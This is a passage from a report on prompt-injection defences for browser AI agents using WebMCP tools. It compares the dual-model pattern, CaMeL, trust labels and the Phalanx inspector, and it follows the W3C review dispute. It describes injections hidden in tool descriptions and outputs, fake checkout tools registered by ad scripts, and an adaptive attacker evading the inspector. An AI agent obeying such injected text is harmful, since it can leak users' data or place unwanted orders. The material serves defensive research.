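The check in step 4 is necessary because a tool with a harmless description can still return malicious text. The quarantined model has no tools for an injection to misuse, but it may wrongly approve the text, which then reaches the model that does have tools. Phalanx also hides the quarantined model's internal state from scripts on the page, so that an attacker cannot watch the inspection and adjust the text. Chrome's critic, by contrast, receives the proposed action but not the page.

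### The dual-model pattern

The idea of using two models with different powers goes back to a blog post, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). In this design, a privileged model takes the user's request and has access to tools, while a quarantined model handles any content an outsider might have influenced. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

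If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as `$VAR2`, and the privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`. The privileged model sees only the two names, not the email or the summary. Willison considered it crucial that unfiltered output from the quarantined model never reach the privileged one, except output that the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

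Phalanx relaxes this rule. Its quarantined model gives a verdict, which the exception allows, but if the verdict is favourable, the page's text then goes to the privileged model. This protects the privileged model from injected instructions only when the quarantined model detects the attack, whereas Willison's design protects it even when the quarantined model is completely compromised.

The stricter design is hard to use in a browser, because an agent normally looks at each page before deciding what to do next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having the privileged model write a complete plan before anything appeared on the screen, with branches for situations it might encounter. A quarantined model then described the screen, and a yes-or-no check, such as whether a cookie banner was visible, selected the branch. The plans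 averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for tasks in a text-only benchmark. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models.

With WebMCP, the page supplies the list of tools as well as the content, so a privileged model that never read text from the page could not choose between the page's tools.

### CaMeL

Willison's pattern also had a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind addressed in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Suppose the user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The quarantined model extracts the address. An injection in the email cannot make that model send anything, but can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then sends the reminder there without seeing the address.

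Willison (2025) explains the solution in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model writes the task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. The address came from the email, which a stranger could have written, so the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too. The rule for sending mail accepts only trusted recipients, so the system can ask the user before sending the reminder to an unknown address.

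This resembles SOPGuard's labels, but CaMeL does not need a model to identify its own sources, because the program shows that the address came from the email.

### Who marks content as untrusted

Lee and colleagues argue that the dual-model pattern and CaMeL both rely on the system already knowing which content is untrusted. Someone has to supply that information in a form that an attacker cannot forge. They add that defences using several models usually treat the list of tools as legitimate, but any script on a web page can add to that list.

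*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, reports that CaMeL attaches two kinds of label to the output of every function call. "Sources" record where a value came from, and "readers" record who may see it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they are attached to data, unlike the tokens that Phalanx gives to scripts. Values from the user are trusted. Values from tools may be trusted, untrusted, or trusted only under certain conditions.

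Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a calendar. An event's description may be trusted if the user wrote it, but not if someone else did. Who may read the event depends on who was invited. The system often can't settle either question until it has fetched the event. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to determine in advance whether the outputs of 46 functions from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, chat and office tools, were trusted. They could do so fully for 24 functions and only partly for the other 22, which included 13 of the 14 office tools.

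CaMeL's approach therefore works when someone understands each tool. A developer who connects a calendar to an agent can find out how the calendar records authors and write a rule based on that. But the developer of a browser agent has never seen most of the tools the agent will encounter. A site's developers know more about its tools and can set the hint for untrusted content, but a malicious script will leave it out.

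The same problem arises outside browsers. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that existing designs often depend on manual labelling, and that software using the Model Context Protocol cannot reliably get labels from tool servers because the protocol's few annotations are optional. It proposes that servers provide labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is verified. A company could then require certified labels or use only trusted vendors, but a browser that visits arbitrary sites can do neither.

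*Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a defence that can label each field of a tool's result separately, but acknowledges that the method is only as good as those labels. If nobody labels the fields individually, they all get the label of the whole result. In a review tool's result, the shop's star ratings and a stranger's comments would then have the same label.

Users are unlikely to do the labelling themselves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 production agent systems and found none that let users label data by how much they trust it. It attributes this partly to the effort of labelling, but mainly to a mismatch between such labels and how people think about their data.

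A browser agent could avoid judging individual sites by treating everything from every web page as untrusted. An attacker then could not forge a more trusted label. This answers much of Lee and colleagues' objection as it applies to page content, but not as it applies to tools. The shop's checkout tool and an advertiser's imitation would both be untrusted, and the agent would still have to choose between them.

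### Results at four levels of defence

Lee and colleagues compared four levels of defence. The agent had no protection at the first level and received the browser's trust labels at the second. At the third, a fixed rule also removed text regardless of its content. At the fourth, the quarantined model read and judged the text. The attacker injected instructions into either a tool's description or its output.

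The table gives the number of successful attacks in 80 runs, with success defined as in the June study.

| Defence | Injection in the description | Injection in returned content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Labels only | 71 | 38 |
| Text stripped | 25 | 2 |
| Text inspected | 0 | 2 |

Labels alone made no clear difference to either kind of attack. The browser gives a capability to every script that registers a tool, and it assigns the label before the tool returns anything, so the label contains no information about the returned text. A more capable model would therefore not benefit more from the labels.

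Stripping does not require judging what the text means, and it worked as well as inspection for returned content. But it also removes honest text. If a rule replaces the boot reviews with a placeholder, the agent can pass the reviews on to the user but cannot tell whether the boots leak. Stripping was less effective for descriptions because the tool stayed on the list and the agent could still call it.

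Inspection was the only defence that stopped every attack made through tool descriptions. Nearly all the protection in this test against a script that shares the site's origin came from stripping or reading the text, although Lee and colleagues present Phalanx as building the trusted source of labels that earlier designs lacked.

Phalanx is supposed to send text from green tools, the most trusted level, straight to the privileged model. If the malicious tools in the test were green, the quarantined model must have read their descriptions anyway, or it could not have stopped the attacks. A browser maker that followed the routing rule literally might let malicious green tools skip inspection, so inspecting every tool's text, whatever its label, would be safer.

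### How far to trust the inspector

No injection succeeded in 80 runs, which is a strong result, but this would happen about one time in five even if the true success rate were 2 per cent. The runs also used fixed, known injections. In a separate test, an attacker who knew the inspector's instructions got past the description checks in 15 of 16 cases. Lee and colleagues propose holding all tool calls until inspection has finished.

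That result supports a general objection to inspecting content. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) argue that inspection is an arms race, because attackers find a way around each new detector and no detector offers a guarantee. They prefer to classify data by its source and restrict where it may go. They built an agent on this principle and proved mathematically that the underlying language enforces its rules on data flow. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

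This approach requires someone to specify which sources are trusted, which WebMCP does not do. Garby and colleagues accept that real systems sometimes have to raise the trust level of data, so their language has an explicit command for this that an auditor can find in the program.

Phalanx's inspector also, in effect, upgrades data whenever it lets a page's text through to the privileged model. *Causality Laundering* warns that any component that does this must resist manipulation and must not depend on a language model's trustworthiness. Phalanx's inspector is a language model reading the attacker's text, so it fails the second condition, and the adaptive test suggests that it fails the first too. It still helps filter out ordinary attacks, but the agent should not treat text as safe merely because the inspector passed it.

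### Measuring the cost to ordinary tasks

A defence can also fail by stopping the agent from completing the user's task. In the runs with malicious descriptions, the agent completed the task 66 times out of 80 with no defence and 56 times with text inspection. Taken alone, these figures suggest that text inspection caused the agent to complete ten fewer tasks.

Lee and colleagues then ran the tasks with no attack, and the agent completed 61 of 80, five fewer than with the attack. The attack had apparently raised the completion rate. They attribute this to the checkout task, where the malicious tool looked like a natural part of the job and led the agent through more of the legitimate steps. They report p = 0.003 for the effect, but this presumably covers only the checkout runs, because a difference of five runs out of 80 could easily be chance.

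Without a defence, the same attack succeeded in all 20 checkout runs but in only 10 of 20 runs in which the agent had to install a driver. The agent finished the task in all ten driver runs where the attack failed. Attacks can also lower task completion rates, as in the cross-page test, where agents stopped to ask about an invented bank transfer.

Comparing a defence with attacked runs can therefore make it look worse than it is if the attack had helped the agent finish, or better than it is if the attack had distracted the agent. In the second case, completion can rise even if the defence also blocks some honest tools. Lee and colleagues therefore measure completion against runs with no attack. The completion rates of 81 to 85 per cent that they reported in June for their framing attacks came from attacked runs, so the malicious tools may have raised those too.

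Measured this way, agents completed 56 of 80 tasks with the full defence and 61 of 80 without it (p = 0.48). If the defence had no effect on completion, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. But by a standard calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 20 percentage points to a gain of about 7, so the result doesn't show that the defence leaves completion unharmed. Runs with the defence on and no attacker would give a more direct measure, because any task that failed because of the inspector would be a false alarm.

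Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL this way with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no injections. CaMeL completed 49. Many of the other tasks failed because the model had written a poor plan, but CaMeL's security rules blocked at least 17 harmless ones. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it could complete.

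## The dispute over where the boundary should be enforced

The defences against these attacks work in different places. SOPGuard adds checks to the agent's software, Chrome's origin lists are part of the browser, and WebMCP-Phalanx would change WebMCP itself. W3C's review of WebMCP, which began in 2026 and was unfinished at the end of October, has become an argument about whether the agent's software, the browser or WebMCP should enforce the boundary.

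Google and Microsoft lead the WebMCP proposal, with Dominic Farolino and Brandon Walderman as its main contacts. W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) checks whether new features suit the web as a whole. Four of its members took on the WebMCP review: Christian Liebel, Marcos Cáceres, Ehsan Toreini and Matthew Atkinson. W3C's privacy and security groups are also reviewing it. Apple's WebKit team and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publish their own positions on proposed features. Cáceres also contributed to WebKit's response, and Toreini attends meetings of the group that writes WebMCP.

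The W3C TAG publishes its discussions in *Incubation* (2026). Members give their own views there, and in August Cáceres asked outsiders not to assume that the TAG had reached a position.

### From a threat list to a formal review

In November 2025, Victor Huang of Microsoft presented a first list of threats in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025). Huang assumed that an agent can act with the user's identity, knows details such as their browsing history, and can carry information between sites. The list included prompt injection through a tool's description or output, and tools that request more information than they need. For example, a clothes shop's search tool needs a size and a maximum price. If it also has fields for age, pregnancy and location, a helpful agent may fill them in, and the shop can then profile the visitor without consent. Huang ended by asking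 which responsibilities belong to WebMCP's design and which to the agent.

By December the group had added a security document to its public files, and Huang thought it had identified 70 to 80 per cent of the threats, according to W3C. The group also discussed whether the browser should ask the user for consent before a tool runs. The site and the agent might then both ask, and a malicious site might insert its own text into a dialog that users trust. Johann Hofmann of Google suggested that the specification could require agents to obtain consent. Walderman worried that software on the agent's side, such as an extension, could skip the consent request.

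In February, Tom Jones called WebMCP a "privacy / security nightmare" on W3C's security mailing list and complained that its public explainer had only two sentences on security. Hofmann (2026) replied that a separate document covered the main risks, and offered to meet the security group. According to W3C's *Security Interest Group Plenary Call* (2026), the group was still deciding in April whether to raise individual issues or reconstruct the threat model that WebMCP's designers had left implicit.

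On May 14 the WebMCP group resolved to start an early review with the TAG and the security and privacy groups. W3C does not require this for a community group's draft, but the chair wanted it because of the strong interest in WebMCP. Nobody had yet written a formal threat model, and Farolino said it "exists in our heads", according to W3C. The group approved the formal review requests in late June, and W3C's security specialists held two sessions on WebMCP in July. While the threat model was still a draft, sites in Chrome's public trial were registering tools for ordinary visitors.

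### The case for protection in the agent or browser

Farolino made the main argument for the proposal at a meeting with TAG members on August 5. Its premise is that agents already use websites without WebMCP. For example, a careless agent can type the user's social security number into a pizza shop's ordinary form. The research supports this premise, since neither the leaks measured by Roesner and Kohlbrenner nor those measured by Wang and colleagues involved WebMCP tools.

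Farolino's second premise is that no interface for web pages can prevent such leaks. A script in one frame has no access to what the agent read elsewhere, so it cannot detect that a number entered in its form came from the user's email. SOPGuard and Chrome's gate both run their checks outside the page for this reason.

Farolino concluded that the remedy belongs in the agent or the browser, and that reviewers should not hold WebMCP responsible for the general risks of agents. If W3C rejected WebMCP, agents would continue to mix data. Farolino said that W3C's security group was sympathetic to this view. Hofmann had made a similar point in June, when the group was completing a security questionnaire. According to W3C, Hofmann did not want the answers to present an existing risk of agents as new.

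The argument is convincing for data that an agent carries between sites, but it doesn't cover every threat to WebMCP. For example, an advertising script that registers a false checkout tool attacks a tool registry that exists only because of WebMCP. Rules in the registry can help there, as Phalanx showed by stopping scripts from removing each other's tools.

Supporters also argue that WebMCP would make agents easier to control. Idan Levin, whose company has published a benchmark of WebMCP, told the TAG that a dedicated interface gives one clear place to limit and monitor what agents do. Levin added that an agent searching the page's structure for possible actions reads more untrusted text, which gives prompt injection more opportunities. Sarah Drasner of Google wanted reviewers to compare the web with and without WebMCP, since agents already read pages directly. With WebMCP, a site can at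 least declare that a tool only reads data. Drasner acknowledged that this still relies on the agent to use the declaration properly.

A single control point works only if agents cannot bypass it. Brosset notes in *AI agents and the web* (2025) that WebMCP does not prevent agents from reading or operating a page by other means. A shop could log every call to its checkout tool and still miss an agent that clicked the checkout button. WebMCP also may not reduce how much page text an agent reads, because the browser may send a screenshot or the page's structure along with the tools.

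### The case against standardising first

Atkinson accepted that agents already carry these risks, but thought that anything W3C adds to the web platform should improve on the present situation. WebMCP would introduce agents into the platform itself, and Atkinson thought that doing so without resolving the risks would make matters worse. Lola Odelola, who chaired the August meeting, agreed, saying that W3C puts users ahead of site authors and should not standardise an industry practice merely because it exists.

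Drasner thought it infeasible to wait until the risks were resolved, because prompt injection was already happening. In June, Toreini had taken a position between the two, expecting attackers to exploit WebMCP but also expecting something like it to arrive anyway, and so preferring to steer it.

Part of this disagreement is about how much WebMCP would increase the use of agents, which nobody has measured. If agents merely call tools where they now click buttons, WebMCP may reduce the risk of each task. But if it makes agents cheap and reliable enough for many more people to use them in logged-in accounts, total harm could rise even though each task is safer.

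Another objection is that WebMCP has no permission layer. Cáceres said in September that the people working on WebMCP knew this was still missing. A browser asks the user before a site uses the camera, but a site can register a tool without asking anyone. The agent's maker largely decides when the user has to approve a call. In July, Cáceres asked what happens when an agent meets a login prompt. Odelola reported that Nick Doty, who chairs W3C's privacy group, had opened an issue about risks for which the WebMCP group had listed no mitigations.

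The group has continued to work on letting a running tool involve the user. In June it agreed to specify a mode in which the page itself collects the user's input. It postponed a mode in which the agent displays a form and another in which the user visits a separate address, which could keep a password out of the agent's history. Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla had warned in May that an abusive site might bombard users with such requests. None of these modes would be a permission layer in Cáceres's sense, because the tool controls when the user is asked.

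WebKit complains that nobody can verify tool descriptions. This draws on WebMCP's own specification, which states, in a passage quoted by Hidde, that there is "no guarantee" that a tool does what it declares. Ordinary pages have the same weakness, since a button marked "Save" can place an order. However, the user can see the button and may notice something wrong, while a tool's description goes only to the agent.

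### Tools or better HTML

WebKit instead proposes improving what people and agents already share. Mike Wyrzykowski of the WebKit team compared an agent to assistive technology, such as a screen reader, which should operate a site as its user would. Grigsby (2026) quotes and supports this argument in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*. If an agent cannot work out how to use a site, WebKit wants developers to fix the gap in HTML or in ARIA, the labels and roles that developers add for assistive technology, so that the improvement helps everyone.

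Giving users and agents the same controls matters for security because it makes agents easier for users to supervise. In *Concerns about coherent user-agent experience*, Goren (2026), who works on web accessibility, warned Chrome's developers that differences between what agents and users can do may create security risks. Goren added that sites may neglect these differences because people cannot easily check how agents behave.

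Critics have suggested ways to keep the interfaces for people and agents together. Gustafson, in *WebMCP Should Prioritize People over Agents*, would let a site opt a form in and have the browser build the agent's version from the form's existing labels. Developers would write separate text for agents only as a last resort. Valkhof (2026), in *WebMCP is an exciting feature built for the wrong target*, likes the idea of tools but wants the browser to show them to users as well, in a bar listing the page's features.

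The group behind WebMCP considered using ARIA in November 2025 but decided against it because developers might then write ARIA labels to suit agents, which would make pages less accessible to the people who depend on those labels. In June, Atkinson told the TAG that some developers were already putting text meant for agents into ARIA attributes.

Supporters also say that many tasks do not fit into forms. Yoav Weiss, who is deploying WebMCP on Shopify shops, listed tools for browsing collections, managing orders, switching between versions of a product and searching a shop's policies. Weiss saw no practical way to define HTML for all of these in advance, let alone for sites that aren't shops. Levin argued that HTML able to describe every action, with its inputs and side effects, would be another tool layer. Farolino noted that Apple's own Siri operates Mac apps through App Intents, a system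 much like WebMCP's scripted tools, even though Mac apps are known for their accessibility.

Farolino and Levin gave the TAG figures to support the case for tools.

| Who gave the figure | What it compares | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Farolino | Tools registered in Chrome's trial, by script or by marking up a form | About 172 million by script, about 20,000 by form |
| Farolino, citing independent developers | Tools against operating the page | 3 to 8 times cheaper in tokens, 4 to 5 times faster |
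| Levin, from the company's own benchmark | Operating the page against tools | About 5 to 10 times the tokens and cost, 4 to 5 times slower |

The figures in the first row are uncertain. According to W3C TAG, Farolino put the number of form registrations at a couple of million at the meeting a day earlier. Scripts would still be far ahead using the larger of the two form counts. But a page registers its tools again each time it loads, so the totals depend heavily on traffic to a few large sites and don't show how often agents used the tools. Cáceres was unimpressed by developers' preference for scripts, remarking in September that JavaScript developers will use any JavaScript interface they get.

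The other rows are good evidence that tools save time and money. They don't show whether agents that use tools leak less data or resist injection better, which is what the dispute over layers depends on.

Osman (2026), in *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility*, accepts part of each side's argument. An agent can learn from a page's structure that there is a date picker and a box for the number of passengers, but that structure cannot express the whole task of booking a family's flight, as a tool can. However, the add-to-cart tool in the specification's example bypasses the page and contacts the shop's server directly. If the visible button didn't work for someone using a screen reader, the agent would still succeed, and the shop might never discover the fault.

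Osman therefore proposes that each scripted tool should work through a real control on the page, which would also give the user something to watch while the agent acts. In the Chromium proposal for the trial, Google acknowledged that sites might have to duplicate existing functions, but similarly hoped that most tools would be thin wrappers around code the page already used. WebMCP does not require tools to reuse the page's controls or code.

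### Positions by the end of October

WebKit formally opposed WebMCP in June 2026. According to Osman, Google then asked whether WebKit would accept a version limited to forms, and what changes could make scripted tools acceptable. WebKit had not answered by mid-June. WebKit's *Standards Positions* describes all such positions as open to revision.

Mozilla has been more receptive. In June one of its reviewers proposed the label "neutral", which Mozilla uses when it is not convinced of a proposal's merits but sees no significant harm in it. By August, Farolino, a supporter of the proposal, was reporting that Mozilla agreed on the need for explicit tools and supported the scripted interface, with some opinions about its design. On October 9, Farolino was still working with Mozilla on changes intended to win its support, and Mozilla had not issued an updated position.

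Google and Microsoft both back the proposal, and Farolino says the companies found that tools gave users a much better experience than having their agents operate pages. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, questions Microsoft's commitment because it kept the feature behind a setting in Edge. But Microsoft also ran a public trial, which suggests it has more confidence in the feature than Nabors thinks.

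The companies also disagree about where the work should continue. In June the WebMCP group was preparing to move the proposal into a formal working group. According to W3C, VanderSloot said Mozilla had no strong opinion but that advancing the proposal made sense. Farolino reported that Apple's early feedback was to move the work away from the current group structure. Cáceres wanted W3C to hold a workshop and start again in a new group with a wider range of opinions.

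In October, Farolino asked the TAG to wait for Mozilla's position and for W3C's annual meeting at the end of the month. Some members wanted to publish anyway, since advice is most useful while a design can still change. Members also had trouble choosing a label for their verdict. One option was "satisfied with concerns," but Cáceres recalled that another group had focused on the word "satisfied" and ignored the concerns.

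The TAG's latest published outcome is an interim comment, explicitly not a resolution, that Liebel posted on October 26. The TAG agrees that agents can be slow, unreliable and expensive on today's pages, and that WebMCP addresses this. The TAG also lists concerns that WebMCP's developers should deal with before release, but its members have not agreed on how much each one matters.

The main concern is that WebMCP describes a page in a form that only agents can use. Some sites might eventually stop working for people who browse without an agent, and users might have to ask an agent which tools a page offers. Some members want the group to finish the form-based version before browsers release the scripted one. The TAG also notes that tools still depend on how well a model understands their descriptions. It suggests a new name because WebMCP is not part of the Model Context Protocol.

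Security hardly appears in this list. The TAG plans to cover it in a separate document on agentic browsing, along with privacy and how users delegate their identity to agents. This is close to Farolino's argument that the general risks of agents belong at another layer. But the TAG also says that the concerns in that document will be relevant to WebMCP, so covering them separately does not exempt the proposal from them.

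### Who would have to do what

The two sides assign different duties to the site, the browser and the agent. The table combines the views of several people on each side, who do not agree on every point.

| | Supporters of WebMCP | Critics of WebMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Describe its tools accurately, set honest hints and, ideally, reuse the page's existing code | Build one accessible interface for people and agents |
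| Browser | Control which documents may offer and call tools, and help obtain the user's consent | Give the agent the same labels and controls that people use, and apply the web's permission rules |
| Agent | Keep one site's data from reaching another, judge the tools and ask before risky actions | Operate the site as the user would |

One case in Huang's 2025 list tests this division. A shop offers a tool called `finalizeCart`. The user only wants to look over the cart, but the agent calls the tool, which places the order. Huang asked whether the agent should take the blame for misunderstanding the name, or the shop for choosing an ambiguous one.

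Under the supporters' division of responsibility, the shop and the agent have both failed, because the shop should have written a clear description and marked the action as consequential, and the agent should have asked the user. The browser has done its part if the document had permission to register the tool. Hofmann would give the browser a somewhat larger role, having argued in May that hints should be fixed values instead of free text so that ordinary software could withhold certain tools before they reached the model. Like other hints, fixed values would not restrain a dishonest shop.

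Under the critics' division, the agent would press the same button as a customer. The button's label might mislead both of them, but the shop would have a stronger reason to correct it, because customers would be placing unwanted orders too. The agent would still have to decide whether to press the button, and it could still copy private data into a form on the next site it visited.

Neither division addresses the advertising script that shares the shop's origin. That script could change a button's label as easily as it could register a tool, so even with better HTML, browsers would still need to record which script made a change.
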